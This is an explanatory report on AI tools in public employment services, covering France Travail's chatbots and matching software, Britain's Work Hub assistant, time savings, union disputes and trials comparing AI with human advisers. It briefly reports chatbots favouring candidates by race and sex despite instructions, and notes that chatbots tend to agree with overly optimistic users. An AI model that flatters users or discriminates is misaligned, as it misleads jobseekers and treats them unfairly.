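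The true loss of accuracy could be smaller or larger than these figures. The test measures how well a tool predicts the jobs people got in the past, so a list that steered women towards well-paid jobs that employers had unfairly denied them would score badly. But jobseekers might ignore suggestions far from what they asked for, and Bied and colleagues warn that the service would then lose accuracy without reducing inequality. Only a trial with real users could show how large the loss is.

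Chatbots need different remedies, and instructions not to discriminate are unreliable. Keita and colleagues cite 2025 tests in which simple instructions failed once the prompt included realistic context, and the models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. An adviser can make a rough check by asking the same question several times with a man's name and several times with a woman's, and comparing the answers. It should also help to leave out the client's name and give the chatbot their full work history and wishes, although none of these studies tested that as a remedy.

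The most useful evidence on public services' own tools may come from the trial with France Travail that J-PAL describes. It will test whether software that suggests candidates to advisers ranks women and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods too low, and whether it recommends some people too often.

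## How do advisers use the tools, and does their advice change?

Advisers mostly use AI for the paperwork around a meeting, such as searching a client's file, writing up notes and drafting emails or job adverts. It saves them time, though probably less than the best examples suggest. There is much less evidence that it changes the advice they give, and almost none on whether their clients find work sooner.

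### One case from preparation to follow-up

France Travail has tools for nearly every stage of a case. Three French government inspectorates counted 68 uses of AI at the agency in early 2026 (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, 2026). Staff were already using 27 of them, and the other 41 were on trial.

Before the shop assistant's second meeting, her adviser needs to know what she has done since the first one, which normally means clicking through several programs. A tool called NEO lets the adviser ask questions about her file in ordinary language. One adviser told the inspectors that NEO picks out the parts of a file that matter for the interview.

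Advisers often type while the client talks. ChatFT écoute ("listening") is meant to cut the time they spend at the keyboard, and 30 advisers in four regions were testing it. After the meeting, the adviser can use ChatFT, the agency's own chatbot, to draft a summary of the interview, an email about the next steps and a better version of the client's CV.

Some weeks later, a hotel advertises for a receptionist. MatchFT compares the vacancy with jobseekers' profiles and gives the adviser a list of candidates. The adviser picks some of them, and the software texts each one to check that they are interested and meet the adviser's criteria. The adviser sees the results before introducing anyone to the hotel.

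| Stage | Tool | What the adviser still decides | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | NEO | What to raise in the meeting | The file has the wrong occupation code, and the answer repeats it |
| Meeting | ChatFT écoute | What to ask and what to agree | The notes leave out that she can't work evenings |
| Writing up | ChatFT | Whether the draft is right | The adviser skims a well-written draft and misses the gap |
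| Finding candidates | MatchFT | Whom to contact and whom to put forward | She isn't on the list, so nobody thinks of her |

NEO's summaries can go to other departments and to partners such as Cap emploi, which supports disabled jobseekers, so an error that would once have stayed in one adviser's notes may reach someone who has never met the client.

With MatchFT, the adviser chooses candidates both before and after the text messages, but only from the people on the list. The messages could also lead the adviser to overlook good candidates. If a candidate doesn't reply, the adviser may assume she isn't interested, when she may have a new phone number or think the message is a scam.

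### How many advisers use them

France Travail started testing the chatbot ChatFT in March 2024 because it thought staff were probably already using ChatGPT and similar tools. It based the features on users' requests, and by the end of 2025 about 51,000 of its 55,000 staff had adopted ChatFT.

That number probably includes many people who rarely use it. Cunéo and colleagues also report that all the agency's AI tools together affected almost 37,600 staff at the beginning of 2026, or 60% to 70% of the workforce. Both figures can be right only if "adopted" means something weaker than "affected", such as having opened the chatbot at least once.

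Managers told the inspectors that they had trouble persuading some staff to use the tools, and uptake varied between branches. Branches can introduce the tools as they like, and some appointed coordinators while others set up a working group. The managers thought it mattered a great deal whether they used the tools themselves.

Staff drop tools that don't help them. UCANSS, which coordinates personnel policy for the French social security funds, tested a legal research assistant but abandoned it because few people used it. The inspectors took this as a reason to involve staff from the moment an organisation decides what it needs.

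Staff also use AI tools that their employers haven't provided. Cunéo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by an organisation of senior local government managers, in which 40% of French local authority staff used AI without permission. Careers advisers in schools, universities and private practice rarely have anything like NEO or MatchFT, so a general chatbot is the obvious tool for them too. It can draft a letter or suggest questions for a session, but it doesn't have the client's file unless the adviser pastes it in, which may break confidentiality. France Travail built its own secure chatbot partly to avoid this problem.

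### How much time they save

Writing has become a bigger part of advisers' work. Between 2017 and 2024, annual visits to the French agency's branches fell from 14.8 million to 8.5 million, while emails rose from 19.5 million to 34.3 million. If the agency's roughly 20,800 support advisers shared the 2024 emails equally, each would get seven or eight per working day.

The most striking example of time saved comes from one adviser who works with employers, who told the inspectors that drafting a job advert used to take about 15 minutes and now takes three or four. The effect on the whole agency is small. Employers registered 3.6 million vacancies in 2022. If advisers had written all of those adverts and saved 11.5 minutes on each, they would have saved 690,000 hours, the work of about 430 full-time staff, or less than 1% of the agency's workforce. The true saving must be lower because employers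 write many adverts themselves.

Cunéo and colleagues report a broader estimate by France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, which put the gross benefits of AI at the agency between 2017 and 2025 at almost €120 million, against €108 million spent on developing the tools. Spread over nine years and about 52,000 full-time posts, the benefits come to roughly €256 per post per year. If an hour of staff time costs €35, that is worth about seven hours a year, or ten minutes a week.

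The average probably understates what the newest tools save, since ChatFT spread only in 2024 and 2025. But part of the benefit came from retiring old technology, which saves money but not advisers' time. The cost is uncertain too. Cunéo and colleagues put the agency's AI spending at €18.7 million from 2023 to 2025, while Boursorama's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) puts it at nearly €15 million for 2025 alone. These figures and the court's probably don't cover the same costs.

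In answers to a questionnaire, management said that ChatFT, NEO and Panoptes, a tool that sorts incoming documents, all cut costs, save time, and improve working conditions and public image. But management has an interest in the tools' success.

In a survey, staff at France's regional health agencies, who do similar office work, estimated how much time AI saved them. Among those who had used it for more than nine months, 56% reported saving at least an hour a week, and about a quarter reported saving more than five hours. Among those who had used it for less than three months, only 31% reported saving at least an hour. Practice probably explains some of the difference, but people who found the tools useless will have given up before nine months, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody improved.

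Tools that save time on one task can also create work on another. In an OECD survey of public employment services, almost 95% said that AI had simplified some of their processes, and nearly three quarters said that it had created new tasks for staff. One such task is correcting the adverts that the LegO software rejects.

### The dispute over jobs and workload

The dispute between France Travail and its unions is mainly about how to use the time the tools save. Suppose an adviser has eight half-hour meetings a day and spends five minutes preparing for each and ten minutes writing notes. If the tools halve the preparation and note-taking, the adviser gains an hour a day. The agency can use that hour to make each meeting about seven minutes longer, to add one or two meetings, or to employ fewer advisers. The tools work equally well in all three cases, but clients benefit differently, and perhaps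 not at all if there are fewer advisers.

In June 2026 an AFP report in Médias24, *Chez France Travail, l'IA s'installe, pour les agents et les demandeurs d'emploi*, said that France Travail's management wanted AI to let staff concentrate on human relationships and help more people back into work, and that the unions wanted safeguards. The unions feared job cuts, according to Boursorama, and feared for the profession itself, according to 24matins' *France Travail déploie l’IA à grande échelle, les syndicats alertent* (2026). A machine-written entry in an OECD database, *France Travail's AI Deployment Raises Union Concerns Over Job Security*, also lists more intense work among their concerns and mentions planned negotiations.

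The agency made this argument before ChatFT. In 2024 its director general answered criticism of its algorithms by calling them decision aids that free advisers from administrative work. The union Solidaires (2024) dismissed this as a stock phrase and pointed out that the director general hadn't denied that the agency was profiling people.

The best figures come from a budget report to the Assemblée nationale in late 2025. France Travail planned to move 3,700 full-time posts, about 7% of its staff, into direct work with jobseekers and employers by 2027. Simpler procedures were to free 1,000 of them. AI was also among the measures, but no number of posts was attributed to it. Separately, the government's draft budget for 2026 would have cut 515 posts, about 1%. The MP who wrote the report opposed the cut as economically inefficient and socially risky.

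These numbers support management's claim that it wants to move staff rather than cut them. They don't show that advisers will have more time for each person, because the agency's targets are rising as well. It was aiming for 980,000 checks on people's job search, up from 600,000 in 2024, and for 1.5 million in 2027. If the number of staff doing these checks stayed at its mid-2025 level of 808, each would go from five or six checks a working day to more than eight. Its 5,427 employer advisers would each have to approach about 110 employers in 2027, compared with 74 a year under the earlier target of 400,000 approaches. Some of the 3,700 posts will presumably go to this work, but the unions have good reason to ask how many.

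Software may take on some of the checks. La Quadrature du Net regards a generative AI tool for this purpose as a national pilot and wants the agency to withdraw it at once. The section on mistakes mentions the group's document on the tool.

In other French public bodies, the time saved could go to advising or lead to job cuts. At the centre that manages local government staff in Haute-Savoie, an AI tool that pre-checks personnel decisions freed 20% of a team's time. The centre used that time to advise local authorities, and fewer people left the team. Urssaf, which collects social security contributions, told the inspectors that job cuts looked possible in the long term but that it couldn't yet estimate how many.

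The unions could settle part of the argument by asking for the average length of a meeting and the number of clients per adviser before and after each tool arrived. Up to 25% of staff joined strikes in 2025, but the parliamentary report links the tension to an earlier plan to cut 500 posts, which the government dropped, and not to AI.

### Do advisers follow the software's suggestions?

Drafting tools mainly change how long the work takes. Tools that suggest a vacancy, a candidate or a training programme can change the advice itself, but only if advisers pay attention to the suggestions.

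Caseworkers in a Swiss experiment largely ignored software that predicted how each unemployed person would fare after each available programme and pointed out the best one. Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) describe the experiment in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*. In the offices that took part, a random half of the caseworkers got the predictions and the other half worked as before. Caseworkers remained free to choose any programme. The researchers concluded that services would need stronger incentives if they wanted staff to follow such predictions. The experiment provides little evidence about the quality of the predictions because caseworkers rarely acted on them.

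By contrast, the Swiss officials in the refugee trial described earlier usually accepted the software's choice of canton. They probably knew far less about each case than a caseworker who has met the client, so they had less reason to prefer their own judgement. They also had to send each person somewhere, and the recommendation gave them a ready answer.

Poland is the clearest example of advisers accepting a tool's decisions too readily. From 2014, its job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a person's group but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015, *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*). Poland has since abandoned the system.

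In Portugal, counsellors see a score for each person's risk of long-term unemployment. Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use*, found that a score that looks simple is complicated to use once counsellors combine it with their own judgement. In a later field test, Zejnilović and colleagues showed staff the reasons behind a model's predictions. The explanations made staff slightly more confident in their decisions but hardly improved the decisions.

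Advisers can also be selective about when they use the tools. Recruiters at the Danish site Jobindex decide whether to look at the software's suggested candidates partly by how hard the job seems to fill (see the section on bias). This may be sensible, since a recruiter who already knows three good candidates has little to gain from a list.

### Ignoring good suggestions and accepting bad ones

An adviser can accept a tool's wrong suggestions or reject its right ones, and a service that tries to prevent one error may cause the other. Suppose a tool suggests the right programme in 80 cases out of 100, while an adviser working alone would choose the right one in 70. The table shows four ways an adviser could use the tool, assuming that an adviser who rejects a wrong suggestion always finds the right programme.

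| Adviser | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 20) | Good suggestions rejected (of 80) | Right choices in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | – | – | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects rarely, usually for good reason | 12 | 4 | 88 |
| Rejects often, usually without good reason | 8 | 20 | 68 |

An adviser's judgement improves on the tool's suggestions only when the adviser rejects more wrong suggestions than good ones. A manager can't see this from the rejection rate. The third adviser rejects 16 suggestions, but so would someone who rejected four wrong ones and 12 good ones, and that person would end up with 72 right choices. To tell the two apart, the service has to find out what happened to the clients, including those whose adviser accepted the suggestion.

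A heavy workload can lead advisers either to ignore a tool or to rely on it too much, depending on which takes less effort. Ignoring the predictions took the Swiss caseworkers no effort, so busy ones had good reason to do it. With a tool like MatchFT, picking names from the list takes a few clicks and searching outside it takes much longer, so a busy adviser will probably stay within the list. If carefully checking one suggestion takes five minutes, checking 100 takes more than eight hours, and a British work coach with ten-minute appointments will rarely do it.

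Explanations of a tool's score help only if the adviser can check them. An adviser can easily confirm that there are few vacancies in a client's occupation, but "low predicted probability of employment" mostly restates the score. Estonia's OTT shows the factors behind each prediction, but it uses about 60 variables, too many for any adviser to weigh during a meeting. The most useful explanation is probably one that reveals a mistake in the client's record, such as a driving licence the client no longer has.

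Targets affect how advisers use the tools, because advisers prioritise what their managers count. If a branch has to fill vacancies quickly, an adviser has little reason to accept a suggestion of a six-month course, however good it is. If the branch counts contacts with candidates, an adviser can easily reach the target by texting everyone on a list.

When advisers must give a written reason for every rejection, they accept more suggestions, both good and bad. The requirement also makes rejecting a suggestion riskier for the adviser than accepting one, because a wrong rejection leaves a signed record, while an adviser who accepts a bad suggestion can blame the software. A service could reduce this imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases, accepted or rejected. A later section covers whether an adviser who almost always accepts suggestions still counts as human oversight,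 which is partly a legal question.

None of these experiments tested a recent language model. A model that can discuss a client's case, answer objections and draft the referral may well persuade advisers more often than the numbers shown in these experiments did. This would make its good suggestions more useful but its bad ones more harmful.

### Does better-supported advice lead to better results?

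The closest thing to a measure of quality comes from another French public service, a government site where people comment on their dealings with public bodies. AI suggests replies, and civil servants edit them before sending. The average response time fell from 19 days to three, and 68% of users found the AI-assisted replies useful, compared with 57% for other replies. Users may have preferred the AI-assisted replies because they came faster, and a reply to a complaint isn't career advice. But the figures suggest that drafting tools needn't make correspondence worse.

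Jobseekers complain mostly about support that doesn't fit them. In *Usage de l'IA et accessibilité des services numériques*, the MP Obono told the French government in June 2026 that people over 50 and those with long experience wanted support better suited to their skills and plans. She thought AI could help advisers make more relevant suggestions without replacing them. Shorter write-ups will help with this only if advisers use the time saved to understand each person's case.

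One promising figure for MatchFT comes from franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026), which reports that the training rate rose by 17% in six test regions. The rise is large enough to take seriously, but it could have other causes, such as extra training places, and the training rate measures how many people enter courses, not how many find work.

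As with recommendations sent to jobseekers, the effect on employment is likely to be small even if the tool is good. Suppose a tool changes an adviser's suggestion for one client in ten, half of those clients act on the new suggestion, and doing so raises their chance of finding work by ten percentage points. Across all clients, the average chance of finding work rises by half a percentage point (0.1 × 0.5 × 10).

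The first section's example needed about 50,000 people in each group to detect a gain of that size. A trial of an adviser's tool needs more, because it has to give the tool to some advisers and not others, and clients of the same adviser tend to have similar results. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of clients per adviser and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 100 clients each and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about three, so each group needs about 150,000 jobseekers, or 1,500 advisers. That is far beyond a small agency. France Travail could do it with about 3,000 of its 20,800 support advisers, and it could measure the length of meetings and the suggestions advisers make in the same trial.

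The planned J-PAL study with France Travail may provide some of this evidence.

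## Can an AI assistant do a career adviser's job?

An AI assistant can do much of a career adviser's job. Current ones can explain what a job involves, suggest occupations, ask about someone's skills and help write a CV, at any hour and without an appointment. They are much weaker substitutes when a client needs an introduction to an employer, help with a problem outside work, or somebody who will notice if they give up. It is still unclear whether people who use an AI assistant find work sooner, because the best trials that measured employment tested older websites or human advisers.

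### What the assistants offer now

One example is Work Hub, a website run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which also runs Britain's jobcentres. Anyone aged 16 or over can use it to search for jobs, build a CV, prepare for interviews and put questions to an "AI work assistant". According to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*, the assistant uses Anthropic's Claude models.

Apart from an email address and technical data, DWP collects only the personal information that people type into Work Hub, so the assistant has no access to a client's benefit record or a work coach's notes. Under DWP's *Work Hub terms of use*, it also doesn't advise on benefits, which is a serious gap for a claimant. If a hotel offers the shop assistant 20 hours a week, Work Hub can help her prepare for the interview but can't tell her how much benefit she would lose by taking the job. Austria's Berufsinfomat,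 described earlier, likewise concentrates on careers and training.

DWP warns users that nobody checks the answers first and that some may be false or out of date. Tests of a related tool, GOV.UK Chat, give some idea of how often this happens. It answers questions using only the guidance on the government's website, and *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%. If errors were independent, someone who asked five questions would have a 41% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9⁵). This is a problem only if advisers make fewer mistakes.

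CareerWise's *The future of career development is human-AI collaboration* cites data from the job site Indeed showing that 70% of jobseekers use generative AI for tasks such as researching employers and drafting cover letters. In Euroguidance's *AI Gives Clients What They Want but Not Always What They Need*, the career counsellor Tillmann Grüneberg reports a survey of 128 upper secondary students. About half had used AI, usually ChatGPT, for career questions, though with so few respondents the true share could be nine percentage points higher or lower. The users mostly asked about courses, salaries and applications, and less often about whether a career would suit them.

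Grüneberg describes AI as potentially "an invisible third party" in a counselling session. An adviser can make it visible by asking new clients what they have asked a chatbot and what it answered. These questions uncover wrong information and options the client has already dismissed. Many advisers may not feel ready for this conversation. CareerWise cites a survey by CERIC, a Canadian career development charity, in which only 14% of career professionals felt fully prepared to use AI in their practice.

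### Britain's "job centre in your pocket"

Work Hub is part of a larger reform. In 2024 the British government announced it would merge the jobcentres with the National Careers Service, which gave free careers advice in England, to form a Jobs and Careers Service. DWP's guiding principle for the service is "digital where possible, human when needed", according to *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026). Computers are to handle routine work so that work coaches have more time for conversations. Another ministry has chosen Anthropic to help build an assistant for the whole of GOV.UK, with employment as its first use.

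Starmer (2026) announced an "AI jobs tool" to help people find jobs and create CVs in *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*. The Star's *Starmer to roll out UK job centre tools* (2026) reported that DWP would try out the assistant for three months and that Starmer would describe the tools as a "job centre in your pocket". The Work Hub home page, *Get work that works for you*, was still labelled "experimental" in August.

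The merger took effect in England on 1 October 2026. About 500 qualified careers advisers and 300 back-office staff moved from contractors into DWP, according to *Hundreds of outsourced careers staff move in-house to DWP* (Mellor, 2026). On 26 October the employment minister, Andrew Western, told Parliament that the government hoped to deliver as much of the reform as possible before the next election, but the new service had no approved budget and its timetable would depend on tests. His answer included no figures on how many people use the assistant or whether it helps them find work.

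The government has given different accounts of who will get a human adviser. FE Week's *Careers advisers promised DWP transition plan within six months* reported in 2025 that people who weren't on benefits would get a digital self-service option. According to CDI's *DWP update on the Jobs and Careers Service*, a summary by the advisers' professional body, the plan by July 2026 was for qualified advisers to concentrate on people with greater barriers to work, whether or not they claimed benefits. In October a DWP spokesperson told Mellor that "everyone" who wanted careers advice could get it by phone or in a jobcentre, and that the department expected about 300,000 customers a year, as before.

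Each qualified adviser has 600 customers a year, or nearly three per working day, which looks manageable. Still, there are about a fifth fewer staff for the same number of customers than when contractors employed an estimated 1,000 people. People can no longer chat online with staff, send an email or request a call through the National Careers Service website. They can still reach a DWP careers adviser by phone, email or in person, but at night they can only use the AI assistant.

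### The job in eight parts

The table gives a rough verdict on each part of an adviser's work. Only some of these verdicts rest on direct evidence.

| Part of the job | What an assistant can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Answer most questions at any hour | Some errors, and little unpublished local knowledge |
| Exploring options | Suggest and compare many occupations | Tends to answer the question without probing it |
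| Assessing skills | Ask detailed questions about past work | Can't watch the person do a task |
| Preparing applications | Draft, correct and rehearse | Rivals have the same help |
| Motivation | Encourage and remind | Easy to ignore |
| Health, childcare and debt | Find the right service | Usually can't arrange it |
| Contact with employers | Help send an application | Has no reputation with the employer |
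| Enforcing benefit conditions | Record job search | Has no legal authority |

The case for automation is strongest for job applications. In an experiment with nearly half a million people on an online labour market, giving jobseekers software that improved the writing in their CVs raised their chance of getting hired by 8% (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023, *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*). Current models can do far more than that software could, but the gain may have shrunk because most jobseekers now use AI and a well-written CV stands out less. An adviser should still make sure that clients have this help, since those without it are at a disadvantage.

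An AI assistant can also be better than a rushed adviser at discovering skills. If it asks the shop assistant what she does outside paid work and follows up on her answer, it could find out in a couple of minutes that she keeps the accounts for her brother's café. But it has to take her word for how well she does it, whereas an adviser could arrange a work trial.

Counsellors object mainly to how AI helps clients explore options. Grüneberg argues that good counselling questions what the client asks for and can be uncomfortable, while AI gives clients the direct advice they think they want. Someone who asks a chatbot how to become a paralegal will get a plan for becoming a paralegal. A counsellor might ask why the client wants to leave retail and find that the real problem is one manager. CareerWise adds that AI tends to increase the number of plausible options without helping people choose.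 These are fair criticisms of how people use ChatGPT, but a developer can instruct a model to ask questions before it suggests anything. Grüneberg also finds it remarkable that many counsellors are so certain AI can't replace the core of their work.

Motivating jobseekers is harder to automate. *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026) describes how DWP, in its research for Work Hub, sorted jobseekers by confidence and effort. People who were "discouraged but trying" kept applying without much hope. Those who were "stuck and overwhelmed" found job search confusing and avoided applying. In user tests, a home page that opened with statements of how people felt did much better than one that opened with a list of tools.

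That probably helps people who visit the site, but the "stuck and overwhelmed" seem least likely to do so. They may also need something other than more options. Crépon and colleagues identified a large group of pessimistic jobseekers in France whose main problems were low effort and low aspirations rather than too narrow a search. An appointment with an adviser puts pressure on such clients to act that a notification doesn't.

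Clients often don't mention problems outside work. Someone who keeps missing morning appointments may be depressed, caring for a parent or trying to save the bus fare. An adviser can notice the pattern and ask about it, while Work Hub's assistant depends on what the client chooses to tell it. Lizzie Crowley of CIPD, the professional body for human resources, argues that face-to-face support is essential for people furthest from work.

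Employers pay attention to a good adviser's recommendation because the adviser has a reputation to protect. If an adviser sends a hotel three unsuitable receptionists, the manager will stop taking the adviser's calls. An assistant that could email every hotel on behalf of every client would have no such reputation, and managers would soon ignore its emails. It could still help the adviser prepare for calls.

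Some of these weaknesses exist because services limit what an assistant can do. Current models can operate other programs for a person, so an assistant with access to the benefit rules and the local nurseries' booking systems could work out the shop assistant's income in the hotel job and request a nursery place. Work Hub doesn't offer this. Enforcing benefit conditions is different because it requires legal authority, which the next section covers.

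### Bob Emploi, an online coach that did not raise employment

In one large trial, online coaching did not get more people into work. The trial tested Bob Emploi, a French website that the non-profit Bayes Impact launched in 2016 using data from the public employment service. The site assessed each user's prospects, suggested occupations and places to try, helped plan the search, and sent reminders and encouragement. It did not list jobs.

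Ben Dhia and colleagues followed 212,277 people who had been registered for less than a year at 254 local agencies. They randomly chose 56.3% of them to receive three emails about the site and an invitation to an information session between April and July 2017. In this group, 27.2% created an account or attended a session, as did 0.2% of the comparison group.

The site slightly changed how people searched. People in the invited group were slightly more likely to use their personal contacts and to follow up applications, and they were 2.4 percentage points more likely to meet their caseworker in the next six months. They didn't search for longer or apply for a wider range of jobs. In a survey that 47,327 people answered, the invited group felt somewhat better supported but slightly less motivated.

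Over 18 months the invitation had no measurable effect on employment, time spent unemployed or benefit payments. The researchers could rule out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points in the share of people who found any work, and a fall of more than two days in time unemployed. They also looked for groups that gained while others lost, and found none.

This is strong evidence against a large effect, but the gains from the recommenders in earlier sections were also small. Sweden's recommender raised employment by 0.6%. On an employment rate of 50%, that would be 0.3 percentage points, which the French trial could have missed. If the 0.4-point limit applies to everyone invited, the gain among those who took up the offer could have been up to about 1.5 points (0.4 / 0.27).

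The result doesn't settle what current assistants can do. The 2017 website couldn't discuss a user's circumstances at length or rewrite a CV for each vacancy, so users had to do most of the work themselves. It also coached people without showing them jobs. In the latest version of the study, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026) suggest that such platforms may need to combine coaching with specific job recommendations. Work Hub offers both.

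Two of the findings probably do carry over to AI assistants. Nearly three quarters of the people invited neither used the site nor went to a session, even though the invitation came from their own employment service. In the comparison group, 69.3% had been too optimistic about how soon they would find work, and the site did not reduce that share even though it gave users an assessment of their prospects. A chatbot may explain bad news better than a web page, but chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which is unhelpful when those users are too optimistic.

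### Assistants compared with counsellors

Some newer studies compare generative AI directly with human counsellors, but they mostly concern students. CareerWise describes a large randomised trial in Chile in which an AI agent on WhatsApp answered students' factual questions very well but had no statistically significant effect on whether they enrolled. Human counsellors raised enrolment and made students significantly more likely to rank a programme first.

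The trial compared the AI and the counsellors by what students did, which is better evidence than ratings of their answers. But an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Enrolment also measures how much the counsellors influenced students, not whether their advice was right, so persuading a student to enrol in an unsuitable course counts as a success. An equivalent trial for jobseekers would have to measure whether they found work and kept it.

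CareerWise also cites a 2026 study of 183 university students, in which AI was good at filling gaps in their knowledge but didn't build the confidence they needed for major decisions. Like the results from Chile, this suggests that AI is weak at getting people to act, which was also Bob Emploi's problem.

People may also want a human adviser even if AI answers improve. In a 2025 study in *BMC Psychology*, also cited by CareerWise, participants preferred a person in emotional situations even when the AI's answers were identical. That preference might weaken if the choice is between ten minutes with a person in three weeks' time and a chatbot now. Many jobseekers face that choice, but these studies don't test it.

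### What human advisers add

The best evidence that ordinary advisers make a difference comes from Amelie Schiprowski's *The Role of Caseworkers in Unemployment Insurance* (2020), which uses unplanned absences among Swiss caseworkers, such as those due to illness. Jobseekers whose caseworker is absent miss a meeting for reasons unrelated to the jobseekers themselves, so comparing them with other jobseekers is nearly as good as a randomised trial.

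People who lost an early meeting because their caseworker was absent stayed unemployed ten days longer on average, an increase of about 5%. The effect was twice as large when the caseworker was among the most productive third, and zero when the caseworker was among the least productive third. An assistant could therefore be worse than a good adviser but no worse than some current advisers.

Ten fewer days on benefits is a large effect for one meeting. If a meeting and its paperwork take an hour of staff time at €35, and benefits cost €40 a day, each meeting saves the service about €365 (10 × €40 − €35), before allowing for displacement of other jobseekers.

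Smaller caseloads seem to help too. *Do Lower Caseloads Improve the Performance of Public Employment Services?* (Hainmueller, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) examines a pilot in which Germany's employment agency hired 490 extra caseworkers for 14 of its 779 offices. Unemployment fell in the areas those offices served, people found work sooner, and savings on benefits covered the cost after about ten months. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) reports a randomised trial of intensive counselling in France. The counselling helped people find work, and the public employment service's programme had about twice the effect of the one run by private firms.

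Part of the measured benefit of human advisers may have little to do with what career counsellors regard as their skill. The German offices with extra staff found more vacancies, but they also monitored jobseekers more closely and imposed more sanctions. Swiss caseworkers check job search too, so a cancelled meeting removes some of the pressure to look for work as well as the advice. An assistant that only advises would not apply that pressure. Counsellors in schools or private practice also can't assume that these results apply to them.

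Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, cover counselling and job-search training more directly.

- Whiston, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Career Choice Interventions*, found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations across 57 studies. That would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 64th percentile. The outcomes were mostly things like confidence in choosing a career, not jobs. Support from a counsellor was one of the most important ingredients.
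- Liu, Huang and Wang (2014), in *Effectiveness of Job Search Interventions*, found that participants' odds of getting a job were 2.67 times those of people who got no help. If 30% of the comparison group found work, that would mean about 53% of participants did. The programmes raised employment only when they both taught skills and worked on motivation.

The second result is implausibly large compared with those of the trials in this report. Small studies with striking results are easier to publish, and many programmes in the analysis were workshops for particular groups. The finding about motivation is still useful because it matches what happened with Bob Emploi. A tool that only gives tips, however good, may lack the motivational support that makes them effective.

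### Cost, hours, privacy and trust

The National Careers Service contracts cost up to £55 million a year for about 300,000 customers, or up to £183 each. An AI conversation almost certainly costs far less, and a service can offer it to people who would never get an appointment. Some agencies will need extra capacity. Isabelle Schlesser, the head of Luxembourg's employment agency, expects to support twice as many jobseekers from 2031 because of new European rules on cross-border workers, according to Paperjam's *Isabelle Schlesser*. She still calls the adviser's role "absolutely essential".

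Opening hours matter to people who can't visit an office in the daytime because they work or look after children. But a service that depends on a website stops working when the website goes down. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reported that a cyberattack disrupted some of DWP's online services in late November 2026.

The assistant's most underrated advantage may be privacy from officials. A claimant who is considering turning down night shifts, or who hasn't applied for a job in a month, has good reason not to tell a work coach who can reduce their benefit. DWP says that it doesn't use Work Hub records for benefit claims, and that it keeps anonymised chat histories for up to 24 months.

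The department's longer-term plan could undermine this. *Building a Modern Employment Service* describes a service that would let DWP see what people on Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, have done and how far they have met the commitments they agreed with their work coach. DWP could do this by recording job applications and keeping conversations with the assistant separate. If claimants suspect that the conversations aren't kept separate, they will tell the assistant only what they would tell their work coach, and its advice will be worse.

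Advisers are also easier to trust because a client can go back to the same person, who remembers the last conversation and can admit to having been wrong. They cope better with cases that don't fit the system, such as a refugee who can't get a reference because their former employer no longer exists. A language model may well know what usually works in that situation, but an adviser can phone a particular employer and ask for an exception.

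### Three ways to divide the work

A careers service can let everyone use an AI tool on their own, add an adviser for people who ask, or have an adviser see everyone and use the tool in the background. DWP's site *Thinking about taking your next step?* is closest to the second option, because it directs people who want personalised advice to either the AI assistant or a careers expert.

The second arrangement may miss the people who need help most, because they aren't necessarily the ones who ask for it. In the Manchester trial, more than two in five of those who registered never searched on the site.

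In a made-up example, a service has 1,000 jobseekers, of whom 700 are coping and 300 are struggling. The tool raises the chance of finding work within three months by one percentage point for those who are coping, but doesn't help the others because they don't open it. An hour with an adviser raises that chance by two points for someone who is coping and eight for someone who is struggling. Two hundred people ask for an adviser, and 150 of them are coping.

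| Arrangement | Adviser hours | Extra people in work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-service for all | 0 | 7 |
| Tool, with an adviser on request | 200 | 14 |
| Adviser with the tool sees everyone | 1,000 | 45 |
| Tool, and an adviser contacts the 300 who are struggling | 300 | 31 |

Advisers get the most people into work by seeing everyone, but this takes by far the most time. Tools can reduce that time. In DWP's trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day, almost enough for two ten-minute appointments. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, notes that the trial focused on staff in central offices, so work coaches might save more or less.

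For every 100 hours of advisers' time, helping only the people who ask gets 3.5 more people into work than self-service alone. Contacting people who are struggling gets eight more into work than self-service alone, but the service has to identify them first, and it will make mistakes. If only 200 of the 300 people it contacted were really struggling, the gain would fall from eight to six, which is still more than 3.5.

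That conclusion assumes that struggling people gain most from an adviser, and the evidence on this is mixed. Liu, Huang and Wang found that job-search programmes helped people with special needs or conditions more than jobseekers in general, but helped the long-term unemployed less than those who had recently lost a job. If the two gains in the example were swapped, offering an adviser on request would get 6.5 more people into work per 100 hours, while contacting the struggling group would get only two more into work. A service could test this assumption on its own clients by offering everyone the same assistant and having an adviser phone a random selection of them.

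## Who decides, and what does the law require?

The employment service is legally responsible for its decisions about jobseekers, even when software suggested them. Under European law, a score can itself count as the decision if the adviser who formally approves the outcome mostly follows it. Profiling tools in Austria and Sweden have tested that rule, and it is still unclear how much an adviser must do for a decision to count as human.

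### When a suggestion becomes a decision

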